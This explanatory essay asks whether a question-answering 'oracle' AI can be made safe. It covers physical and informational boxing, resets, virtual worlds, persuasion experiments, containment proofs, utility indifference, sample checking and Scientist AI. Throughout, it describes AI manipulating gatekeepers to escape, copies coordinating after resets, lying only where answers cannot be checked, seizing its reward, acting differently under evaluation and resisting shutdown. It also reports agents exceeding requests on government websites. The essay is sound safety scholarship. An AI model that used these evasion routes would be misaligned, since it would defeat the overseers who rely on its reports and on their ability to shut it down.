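# Thinking Inside the Box: Whether an Oracle AI Can Be Made Safe

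## What an oracle AI is, and why it might seem safe

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that acts on the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The idea comes from the study of superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than humans at achieving goals across nearly all domains. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could do great harm because it would be so good at achieving them, and getting the goals right has proved harder than researchers expected. An oracle seems to avoid this problem, because its goals may matter less if it can only answer questions.

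In *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), all at Oxford, asked whether a superintelligence that would be unsafe if free to act would be safe as an oracle. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a forum about rationality and AI, Bostrom named the idea. By December 2005, subscribers to SL4, a mailing list on advanced technology, were already arguing about it. One of them, Michael Wilson, thought an oracle would be tremendously dangerous to have around and hard to build, though much easier than the "Friendly AI" that Eliezer Yudkowsky was proposing, an AI whose goals take in the whole of human values. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that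 he had no settled opinion, but that an oracle's goal seemed easier to state. His example was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources of information, and deliver it as a ten-page print-out. Nobody had a comparably short specification for Yudkowsky's most ambitious plan at the time, an AI that would remake the world as humanity would, on reflection, want it.

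Bostrom later compared the oracle with three other forms of advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence*, which Grace (2014) summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-term. A tool is software with no goals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, liked to use Google Maps as his example of a tool, since it displays a route but does not drive the car. He gave this example to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in an exchange they published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

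These forms overlap. Someone who asks an oracle for a plan and follows it exactly gets roughly the result a genie would have produced, and a genie ordered to answer a question is acting as an oracle. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of genie. Bostrom thought, as Grace reports it, that each form could more or less emulate the others, so they differ in how people try to control them but hardly at all in what they could eventually do. An oracle could also be either a tool or an agent with its own goals that can act only by answering questions. The 2012 analysis mostly concerns the agent.

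### The oracle of the 2012 paper

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom made three assumptions about the machine. It runs on a physical substrate of limited extent, such as a computer. Its operators can easily shut it down and reset it. Its background knowledge sits in a separate read-only module, which they can attach or detach. Most ways of controlling an oracle depend on features like these, because operators can't physically confine a system that has no definite boundary or wipe the memory of one they can't reset. But a designer would have to provide these features, and the first superintelligence might not have them.

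They also assumed a clean split between the system's intelligence and its utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent tries to maximise the expected value of that number. The intelligence works out what each available action would lead to, and the utility function determines which result is best. Designers could then replace one goal with another without changing the intelligence. This is a strong assumption, because a trained neural network has no labelled part that contains its goals, and human minds do not obviously divide that way either.

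An oracle's utility function has to score its answers, and rewarding true answers is not enough, because a true answer can be useless or misleading. If someone asks who will win an election, the oracle could reply with an immense list of atoms, every entry correct, and the person would learn nothing. If a man who never beat his wife is asked "have you stopped beating your wife?", "no" is strictly true but leaves the listener believing something false. A good answer would reject the question's assumption. *Thinking Inside the Box* therefore uses "accuracy" to mean informative accuracy, and the accuracy metric, the standard for scoring an oracle's answers, has to measure whether they are both correct and informative.

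Giving informative answers is harder than it looks, because whether an answer is informative depends on who reads it. A system that scores well must therefore predict how human readers will interpret its answers, and it could use the same skill to mislead them.

### The argument for safety

The case for thinking an oracle safe rests on three premises.

1. An oracle affects the world only through its answers.
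2. An answer does harm only if people act on it.
3. People can judge an answer and refuse to act on it.

If all three premises hold, the worst an oracle can do is give bad advice, which people have some experience handling. The argument is appealing because the premises don't depend on the oracle's goals, so a hostile oracle would be as harmless as a friendly one as long as its readers used good judgment.

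### Does an oracle act only through its answers?

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) challenged the argument by looking at how an oracle would produce an answer, before anyone reads it. People who propose an oracle, he wrote, usually say that it would need no goals because it would just answer questions. He thought this was an illusion created by how effortless answering feels. Someone who replies "7:30" when asked the time does not notice wanting anything, but the reply depends on a brain organised for such tasks, a watch bought with money, and a skill of turning the head that began with an infant crawling about out of curiosity. A machine that produces superhuman answers has to do equivalent work. It must choose what to find out, which strategies to try, and probably how to improve its own code, and it must find the very few correct outputs among all possible ones. This is powerful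 goal-directed activity that takes place in the physical world and uses resources.

If an oracle's utility function simply rewards better answers, there is no natural limit to the resources it would use. Tallinn raised this when Karnofsky asked him why a computer could not just report its predictions. He said that the process of calculating the answer must also be safe, and must not turn the planet into computing hardware to produce or check a result. Bostrom had already granted the point in an online comment, where he wrote that a utility function that peaks at maximally correct and informative answers was "clearly unworkable" for this reason. He hoped that the constraints needed to prevent such side effects might be easier to specify than human values in general. He was not sure of this, but he had not been persuaded that it was wrong.

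Yudkowsky considered a version of the constraint in which the AI must affect the world only through its answers and receives an infinite penalty for any other effect. The AI cannot obey this rule, because even a spinning hard drive pulls gravitationally on everything around it. The resulting shifts are about the width of a neutron, but chaotic physics can magnify them into large differences later. Every option therefore carries the same infinite penalty, so the utility function no longer ranks any action above another.

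Yudkowsky admitted that his proposal was silly, and Bostrom's five seconds and named circuits are much more sensible. But the broader point still holds, because "effects", "these circuits" and "answering the question as the programmers meant it" are categories that people find natural, and a superintelligence might divide up the world quite differently. Yudkowsky argued that getting an oracle to respect these limits as its designers understood them was itself a large Friendly AI problem, so building one was no shortcut around Friendly AI, though he did not say it was impossible.

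Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom disagreed about the size of that problem. They wrote that keeping an oracle accurate and contained is "strictly simpler than the general AI safety problem", and that more methods are available for it, since many ways of controlling an AI work better when it is already confined. A safe oracle cannot be harder to make than a safe general AI, because anyone who could build the general AI could order it to only answer questions. But for the oracle to be easier, there must be safe oracles that people could build without knowing how to make a safe general AI. Yudkowsky's essay also contains an argument against this, which is that an oracle able to correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" must already contain a solution to the whole problem.

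That argument applies to an oracle that can answer anything. The three authors also considered oracles for a narrow domain, where their claim is stronger. A system that handles only questions of chemistry does not need to know what the right thing is. Some narrow oracles already exist and are perfectly safe. Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* is the pocket calculator, which far exceeds any human at arithmetic. But limiting an oracle to make it safe tends to make it less useful. Contributors to the encyclopedia Arbital described an oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might well manage to build it safely, but the contributors could not see how to use it to save the world.

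So the first premise is false as stated, because an oracle also affects the world by computing. Designers would have to limit the time, hardware and information it uses. This looks like ordinary engineering for a narrow system, but it is an open problem for a general superintelligence, though plausibly a smaller one than giving the machine the whole of human values.

### Would a safe oracle be enough?

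Even if the designers build an oracle that computes within its limits and answers honestly, the argument for its safety still depends on premises about people, and these are weaker than they sound.

An oracle's answers could do harm even if no person acts on them, because a program could act on them instead. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed an oracle with no drive to improve itself or to do anything except predict. Tallinn thought such a system inherently unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to it. His example was a program that repeatedly asks the oracle which packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. The oracle only answers questions, but together they form a lethal agent. Karnofsky agreed that the oracle would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a human using it to gain control of the world.

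The SL4 correspondents had also worried about this kind of misuse. Wilson observed that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan is letting it optimise the world through them. He called the idea of making one generally available hopelessly naive, and favoured an oracle that careful researchers would build and use in secret. Bostrom accepted that the right to ask would have to be limited, since nobody wants a terrorist asking how best to destroy the world. But he pointed out that every route to advanced AI raises the question of who controls it, and that a group foolish enough to ask an oracle dangerous questions would presumably have built something worse without one. This is a fair reply if the alternative is a careless group building a sovereign, but it doesn't make the careless group safe. Bostrom was more guarded when he later compared the forms of AI. He noted that an oracle or genie leaves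 great power with whoever operates it, possibly a single person, and partly for that reason he did not think it obvious how the forms ranked in safety.

An oracle might manipulate its readers, but even without manipulation they may gradually lose the power to refuse its advice. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described how an AI might stay confined and still end up in charge. Once its advice has a good record, the people who receive it may lack the time or confidence to check it, and following it becomes routine. Officials already stick to procedure to avoid blame for the outcome, and following the machine's recommendation would protect them even better. Sotala also mentioned robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have learned to trust the robot and fire where it points, giving it a gun of its own only removes a formality. In Sotala (2018),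 *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the example is a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so no employee will risk a job by going against it. These scenarios do not show how often people would defer, but they require very little of the oracle beyond being right most of the time.

Competition would add to this pressure. Confinement protects the world only from the confined AI, and Sotala stressed that one group's success means little if another group later sets its own AI free. A group might do so for profit, out of misplaced confidence that the system is safe, because it believes confinement is wrong, or in desperation because it is losing a war. Profit seems the most likely reason. A firm that waits for a human to read and approve each recommendation will be slower than a rival that doesn't. The risk of an expensive malfunction may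 hold back established companies, but that gives start-ups an opening. Sotala also noted that trading firms entrusted enormous sums to software even though a glitch in 2012 cost one of them, Knight Capital, $440 million.

Gwern makes a sharper economic case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that AIs restricted to computing and advising will be less intelligent and less profitable than AIs that act and learn from acting. If so, anyone who keeps to oracles will fall behind on both counts. Armstrong adds in *Tools want to become agents* that when a planning system is asked for the best use of its owner's resources, the system is itself one of those resources. The best plan may therefore be to put it to work as an agent, so even an entirely honest oracle could advise its owners to let it out.

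In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense and users want them. The leading models of late 2026 work as agents with tools. They write and run code and carry out multi-step tasks, whereas an oracle would only describe what to do.

In such a world a safe oracle would be one system among many, and its value would depend on what its owners asked it. In 2005 Bostrom suggested asking an oracle how to build more ambitious AI safely, before anyone launched a system that could transform the world. The advice could be very useful to a group with a long lead over its rivals, but it might come too late if the lead were short.

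## Confining the oracle and protecting its users

Capability control means limiting what an AI can do, know or say, regardless of its goals. Designers who doubt that an oracle has the right goals can still hope to build limits that would hold even if it were hostile. Bostrom later listed four kinds in *Superintelligence*: boxing, or confinement; incentives, which make the AI depend on rewards that people control; stunting, which means running it on inferior hardware or data; and tripwires, which shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Boxing matters most for an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* divides it into physical control, which stops the oracle from acting on the world except through its answers, and informational control, which limits what it can learn and how much its answers can convey.

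### Physical isolation

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought physical isolation was the easy part of confining an oracle. An oracle running on a computer in one room, with no network connection or attached machinery, has little direct means of affecting anything outside, and engineers know how to build such a room. The three also considered isolation necessary because every other precaution depends on it. For example, limiting an oracle to yes-or-no answers is pointless if it can also communicate through a cable.

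But isolation cannot be enough. Sealing every channel would make the oracle safe, but people build it for its answers, so at least one channel to humans has to stay open.

"Thinking Inside the Box" favours simple, inert barriers over clever ones. A clever barrier, such as a monitoring program that decides when to cut the power, has to observe the oracle and respond to it. A superintelligence might predict the response and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Extra parts also give the designers more to get wrong. A thick wall blocks the same things whatever the oracle does, so the designers don't have to outthink the oracle. This is a reason not to rely on tripwires, though operators could still keep some behind the wall.

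AI agents that work online are not confined this way. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond what people asked while searching federal government websites.

### Restricted answers

An oracle that can only reply "yes", "no" or "undetermined" has far fewer ways to influence its readers than one that writes free text, which can contain almost anything, including arguments, promises and appeals for sympathy.

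One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and an answer chosen from *n* possibilities carries at most log₂ *n* bits. With three options, each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and 100 answers carry about 158. If the oracle instead gives a probability to three significant figures, it is choosing among roughly 1,000 values, so each answer carries up to about 10 bits and 100 answers carry about 1,000. Picking one letter of the alphabet takes about 4.7 bits, so a hundred three-way answers could spell out at most 33 letters, and a hundred probabilities a little over 200.

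These figures are upper limits. The oracle risks discovery if it changes an answer the operators can check, so the bits to worry about are the ones nobody can check. For example, hardly anyone could tell whether a probability of 0.412 should have been 0.415. Rounding to the nearest tenth would cut each answer from 10 bits to about 3.5, and the reader would often lose little useful information.

However, the number of bits in an oracle's answers does not measure its influence. "Thinking Inside the Box" points out that even a series of "undetermined" answers can steer people, though it conveys almost nothing about the questions. Operators who have spent a fortune on an oracle will not simply accept such answers. They might reword the questions, give the oracle more information or decide that the restrictions are too tight. An oracle that understood its operators well could foresee which they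 would do.

Restricted answers are also less useful, because a "yes" can confirm that a design will work but can't supply the design. The operators could try to extract a design through a series of yes-or-no questions, but one that takes a million bits to write down would need at least a million answers, and by then the restriction would have done very little to limit how much information the oracle gives out. Armstrong later developed the idea into the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list thought to be safe.

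### Resets

An oracle is more dangerous if it can plan its answers together. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested preventing this by having operators reset the oracle to the same starting state after each answer. It would not remember earlier questions or who asked them, so it could not study its users over several weeks, gain their trust or use one answer to prepare for the next.

Users read the answers in order and still remember them after the oracle is reset, so the wording of a new question may reveal what the oracle said before. A reset also leaves the oracle's goals unchanged. If it has goals for the outside world, every restored copy shares them, and because the copies are identical, each can predict much of what the others would do. They might therefore pursue a common plan without shared memory. Resetting works much better if the oracle's goals don't extend beyond its current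 answer, but then the safety comes partly from those goals.

Resets also rule out conversation, so anyone with a follow-up question would have to explain the background again. This is tedious on a complicated subject and gives the oracle back some of the information the reset removed.

### Virtual worlds

Operators could instead limit what the oracle knows by running it inside a virtual world. If it believed the simulation was all of reality, it would have no reason to try to escape or to influence people outside. The operators could also watch how it behaved when it believed it was free. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in 2010 that a perfectly sealed world would be pointless, since nobody outside could learn anything from it.

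The method might suit an oracle for mathematics, which needs to know very little about the people asking. But to predict whether a new tax would cause riots, an oracle needs to know a great deal about human societies, probably including the fact that they build computers, run simulations and worry about AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw a dilemma for the designers, who must either give the oracle the knowledge it needs to answer social questions, which would also let it recognize the simulation, or withhold that knowledge and leave it unable to answer.

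Once an oracle suspects that it is in a simulation, its behaviour there is poor evidence of what it would do outside it. It might behave well only because it expects someone to be watching.

### Manipulation and the choice of questions

Somebody still reads the answers in all of these arrangements. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that this alone made confinement impractical. He imagined a person shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner, over several years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release.

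An oracle could manipulate its readers without lying, by choosing which true things to mention and how to phrase them. "Thinking Inside the Box" therefore advises care over the questions as well as the answers. Questions should be narrow, answers should be easy to check, and acting on them should be reversible and unlikely to disrupt society.

The paper's example is a request for a better bulldozer. The answer needs to cover engines and steel, with no obvious place for politics or the user's private life. Engineers can check the plans part by part, then build and test a machine. If it is no good, they can scrap it, and if it works, society goes on much as before. A plan for reforming a national economy is much riskier because it has to deal with people's motives, nobody can fully test it without carrying it out, and the damage might be permanent by the time anyone noticed.

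This advice is sensible, but it rules out many of the questions that would make a superintelligence worth building. It also counts against Bostrom's 2005 suggestion to ask an oracle how to build more ambitious AI safely, because the answer would be very hard to check and a mistake might be impossible to undo.

### Evidence on persuasion

In 2002 Yudkowsky used role-play to test whether a person could resist an AI trying to get out. He played an AI in a box, and a volunteer who was sure no argument would work played the gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to stay engaged but could refuse to release him for any reason, and Yudkowsky could not offer real bribes. Both sides agreed to publish only the result. The gatekeepers let him out in the first two games and in one of three later games played for much larger stakes.

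These games prove very little. Yudkowsky was the only person to play the AI, the volunteers came from circles already interested in the subject, and because the conversations are secret, nobody can examine what persuaded them. Letting out an imaginary AI also harms no one, so a gatekeeper might give in more easily than a real one would. On the other hand, a human played the AI, and a superintelligent one could be more persuasive. The games do show that people can be wrong when they feel certain that nothing could persuade them.

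Much larger trials have now tested persuasion by real AI systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

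The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% came to support it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

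Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited it to messages of about 51 words, sent at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Without these limits, its messages had averaged 294 words in the first experiment.

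This supports restricting an oracle's answers, since a limit on length and speed removed the AI's whole advantage over the best humans. The AI was still persuasive under that limit, however, and 51 words is far more than "yes" or "no". The researchers had also told the AI to persuade people by giving them information. Giving people information is an oracle's job, so its operators may find it hard to distinguish informing from persuading.

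The participants were ordinary members of the public with no duty to resist, and moving someone a few points on a scale is very different from getting a guard to break a rule. Changing people's minds may not even change their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 people and found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions. In the second of their two experiments, conversations with the AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but signing a petition takes very little effort. The researchers also cautioned that they had paid people to take part, and that persuaders may not get as much attention in ordinary life. But an oracle's operators would be in much the same position as those participants, because reading its answers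 would be their job.

Results also vary with the AI system and the experiment's design. In an experiment with 5,267 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that the chatbot Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The experiments differ too much for the later results to establish a trend. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than any of these systems, but nobody has measured how well gatekeepers would resist persuasion if they were trained, worked together and saw only very short answers.

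### Can anyone prove that an oracle is contained?

If people are unreliable guards, a program might instead check in advance whether the AI's actions would be harmful. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no program could do this in general. Their proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

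Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a similar procedure for harm. It would take any program, together with its input, and always determine correctly whether running it will harm humans. They showed that this procedure cannot exist:

1. Take any program T and input I, and suppose someone wants to know whether T halts on I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms humans.
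3. The new program harms humans if and only if T halts on I.
4. The harm-checking procedure, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether T halts.

Since T and I could be anything, the procedure would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no procedure can do. To apply this to a superintelligence, the researchers assumed that it could simulate any other program and that at least one operation it could perform would harm humans. They concluded that containment is incomputable.

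The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines containment as stopping the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A cautious operator can settle for a checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless and blocks all the others, including many that would have done no damage. Turing's result does not rule out such a checker.

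The paper's example of "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, has since come to support this reply. No general method can identify them, but people can still solve particular cases. In 2016 about 40 programs with only five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

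Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a chosen standard. But they point out that designers could build systems that are aligned by construction by combining operations from a finite set, each proven to be aligned. They would also require the AI always to stop after finitely many steps. A fixed time limit, like the five seconds in Bostrom's example, removes the halting problem, because one could in principle run the program to the limit and see what it did. In practice, nobody could simulate a superintelligence and all its readers.

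Alfonseca and colleagues considered verifying restricted programs but thought it would not help. Engineers verify systems such as train scheduling, but a superintelligence, they argued, would have powerful sensors and take in the state of the whole world, and people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This objection is weaker against an oracle, which can do without sensors and may cover only a narrow subject. The harder problem is that the harm an oracle does depends on what its readers do with its answers. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine will output only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", but they have no comparable way to prove that nobody will do harm because of the answer.

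## Shaping what the oracle wants and checking its answers

Motivational control means shaping what an AI wants, so that it has no reason to do harm. If it worked, the operators could relax some of the limits on an oracle's knowledge and the length of its answers, making it much more useful. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered three approaches: giving the oracle rules, training it by feedback and writing its utility function directly.

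### Rules

A designer might give an oracle the rule "stay in the box". People understand this at once because they roughly agree on what the oracle is and where it is. The designer has to put that understanding into terms a machine can apply, which is much harder than it sounds because the rule depends on definitions of self, place and time.

An oracle told to stay in its box could copy its program to another computer, which would break the rule only if the copy counts as part of the oracle. The designer could extend the definition of the oracle to copies, but the oracle might then describe a different program for a reader to build. A definition broad enough to cover that program might also cover the oracle's ordinary answers, which have to leave the box. The box is also hard to define. Fixed coordinates in space don't work because the Earth moves, and if the walls define the box, the oracle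 could obey the rule by getting someone to move them. The rule also has to cover the future, or the oracle could stay inside today while arranging to be released tomorrow.

Even careful definitions would rest on the physics the designer knows, and a superintelligence might discover better physics. Before 1905, almost any physicist would have said that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving, so anyone with a rule that relied on a universal "now" would have had to rewrite it. An oracle that made a comparable discovery would have to translate its own rule into the new theory, and it couldn't tell from the rule which translation the designer would have chosen.

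### Training by feedback

Designers may be able to recognise good behaviour even if they can't define it. They could ask the oracle many questions, reward the answers they approve of, and let training adjust the system to earn more reward. Companies train chatbots partly this way.

An oracle trained to tell the truth may instead learn to say what its trainers believe, because both behaviours earn the same reward whenever the trainers are right. They produce different answers only where the trainers are mistaken, which is also where an oracle would be most useful. If the trainers wrongly believe that a drug is safe, they will reward the oracle for agreeing and penalise it for the correct answer, so more training of the same kind makes the problem worse.

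Flattery in language models may be an early example. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that flattering AI promotes dependence and weakens people's intentions to act for the good of others. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) count flattery as a form of misalignment and warn that it can harm psychologically vulnerable users by validating dangerous beliefs or plans. They think training on feedback adds to the problem, because rewarding answers for their effect on evaluators pushes the system to steer people instead of informing them.

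The oracle might also come to value the reward itself. People give the reward, so an oracle with this goal would get the most by controlling them, or the machine that records their ratings. While the oracle is weak, good answers are its only way to earn reward, and its trainers would see nothing wrong. Its behaviour might change only once it was capable enough to get reward in other ways.

### Utility functions

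The remaining approach is to write the utility function directly. The most ambitious version, a fully friendly utility function, would capture everything people value. A machine with this utility function would not need a box, because it would already avoid harming people and confinement would only stop it from helping them. Designers might keep the box in case they had made a mistake, but they would already have solved the general problem of AI safety, which building an oracle was supposed to let them avoid.

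An oracle therefore needs a utility function that makes it safe without describing all human values. Bostrom attempted this by giving the oracle the goal of producing a print-out in five seconds on specified circuits.

### Calculated indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a change that designers could make to an AI's utility function even if they did not understand what that function would lead the AI to do. He imagined an AI with unknown motives and a guard with a finger on a detonator. If the AI cares about being blown up, it will try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, so the guard offers little protection. If it did not care, it would have no reason to do this, and the guard could still destroy it if it turned against people.

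The method, called calculated indifference here, adjusts a utility function so that the agent gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. Let *u* be the AI's original utility function and X a random event with two outcomes, 1 and 0. In Armstrong's example X is a quantum measurement wired to the explosives, which almost certainly comes out as 1 and sets them off. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let U₁ be the average of *u*, weighted by probability, over the worlds where X = 1, and U₀ the same average over the worlds where X = 0. The new utility function *v* is then:

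- *v* = *u*, if X = 0 or X never happens
- *v* = *u* − U₁ + U₀, if X = 1

The compensating term, −U₁ + U₀, makes the average of *v* where X = 1 equal to U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as where X = 0. The agent therefore expects U₀ however likely each outcome is.

Suppose the measurement has a 99% chance of setting off the explosives. The AI's plans are worth 10 on average if it survives and 1 if it doesn't. It can cut the wire, which guarantees its survival but lowers its utility by 0.1 because of the time and effort. Under the original utility function, leaving the wire alone is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, and cutting it is worth 9.9, so the AI cuts it. Under the new utility function, every world with an explosion gains 9. Leaving the wire alone is now worth 10 and cutting it is still worth 9.9, so the AI leaves it alone. Its other preferences stay the same, because all the worlds with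 an explosion gain the same amount. If two of them were worth 2 and 0 before, they are worth 11 and 9 now.

A commenter in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a LessWrong discussion of the idea, thought he had found a way to exploit it. Suppose an agent is indifferent to dying and can enter a lottery with a 1% chance of gaining 99 and a 99% chance of losing 1, so that a ticket is worth nothing on average. If the agent arranged to die if it lost, it would survive only in worlds where it had won. If indifference made death as good as survival, the ticket would then seem to be worth 99 whatever happened. Armstrong replied that the compensation applies only between worlds with the same history up to X. The draw takes place before X, so the method compares losing and dying with losing and surviving, and the ticket is still worth nothing. The commenter agreed.

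A more serious limitation, raised in the same discussion, is that an indifferent AI acts as if X were certain to come out as 0 but may still care about every other safeguard. One commenter expected such an AI to seem cooperative until it was powerful enough to survive anything people could do, because alarming the guard might lead to some other form of shutdown. Armstrong accepted that the explosives might make little difference, but hoped the AI might at least neutralise the other safeguards first, which would give people some time.

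The method also requires access to the utility function, and someone has to sort possible worlds by their histories. Armstrong doubted that humans could do the sorting and thought it potentially dangerous to leave it to the AI. He preferred a quantum measurement for X because its probability stays fixed. If the AI could work out in advance that one outcome was impossible, the calculation would involve dividing zero by zero. Armstrong expected an AI that rewrites itself to replace one indifferent utility function with another unless it had a special reason not to, but he could not guarantee this. Such an AI might also place a higher value on turning against people in worlds where X never happens and the compensation does not apply.

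Indifference is a way to remove one particular motive. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applies it to agents that are still learning their values from people. Such an agent already has some values, which may conflict with the ones it is about to learn and so give it a motive to manipulate the process. Training by feedback has the same problem. The paper describes an indifferent agent that has no such motive. Arbital's *Utility indifference* connects the idea to the shutdown problem, which is to design an advanced agent that lets people switch it off even though this would normally prevent it from achieving its goals. For oracles, Armstrong suggested indifference to whether anyone reads the answers, and this later became a working design.

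### Checking a sample of answers

Operators who don't know what an oracle wants can still check its answers. Suppose it has given 100,000 answers, and the operators verify 1,000 chosen at random and find none wrong. If a fraction *e* of its answers were false, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 0.003, so the operators can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. This still allows up to about 300 false answers among the 100,000.

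A hostile oracle could lie only on the few questions where lying would most help its plans, so even an error rate of 0.3%, which would be excellent if the errors were accidental and scattered, could be dangerous. If it lied only once in 100,000 answers, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 1% chance of including the lie. The operators would need to check 95,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching it.

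The calculation also assumes that the oracle cannot tell which answers people will check. The operators can make this harder to predict by choosing the sample only after the oracle has answered, but the subject of a question may still reveal whether anyone can check the answer. Chemists can test a new compound within days, for example, but nobody can soon verify a forecast for 2080. An oracle could answer truthfully whenever a check was feasible and lie about the rest. If the operators leave out the questions they can't verify, their sample is no longer random, and the 0.3% figure applies only to the questions they can verify.

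The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that tests of AI models before release indicate a weakening in several of the properties that let people monitor them. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that models have also become better at recognising tests as their general abilities have grown. Suspicion alone would not help a dishonest oracle much, because if it suspected every question equally, it would have no safe moment to lie. The problem is an AI that can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each. Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema discusses, provides some evidence on this. The scores appear to mean that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. But cheema found the wording confusing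 and objected that Anthropic had offered little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

### Agreement between oracles

The operators could instead put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, and trust the answer only if the oracles agree. This relies on a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it too. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place, many chose Grand Central Station. The truth could be a Schelling point for oracles because each can find it independently, whereas there are many possible lies and no obvious way to settle on one.

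But a falsehood can stand out too, particularly one that readers would like to hear. If a government asks several oracles whether its expensive new policy will succeed, each can predict that "yes" would please the government and that the other oracles will predict this too. Oracles trained on human approval might all give that answer without any plan to deceive. Designers could make a shared falsehood less likely by building the oracles differently and giving them different goals, but oracles that learn about people from the same evidence may still make the same predictions about what people hope to hear.

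Agreement is also weaker evidence when the answers are short. Three oracles choosing "yes" or "no" at random would all agree a quarter of the time. They would almost never produce the same detailed design by chance, but a detailed design gives an oracle far more room to influence its readers.

### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Boxes and random checks are meant to limit the damage a finished superintelligence can do, whatever its preferences. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with their plan for Scientist AI, which would be trained inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true.

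The Predictor's training data separates facts from claims. A measurement or a proven theorem counts as a fact. Most other text becomes a record of what somebody said, such as the Flat Earth Society stating in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The Predictor must then estimate how likely the claim is to be true. If someone writes that they want power, the Predictor should treat the statement as evidence about that person and explain it without adopting the same goal.

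The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating some initial probabilities on all the data. Its loss measures how far it is from this target and is zero only for a perfect match. The Predictor can predict what its answers would cause, but training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. If two versions were equally accurate, training could not favour one for bringing its developers more money when released. The developers are also not allowed to choose between versions by seeing how well their predictions turned out after release, since that could favour a version that steered events to match its forecasts.

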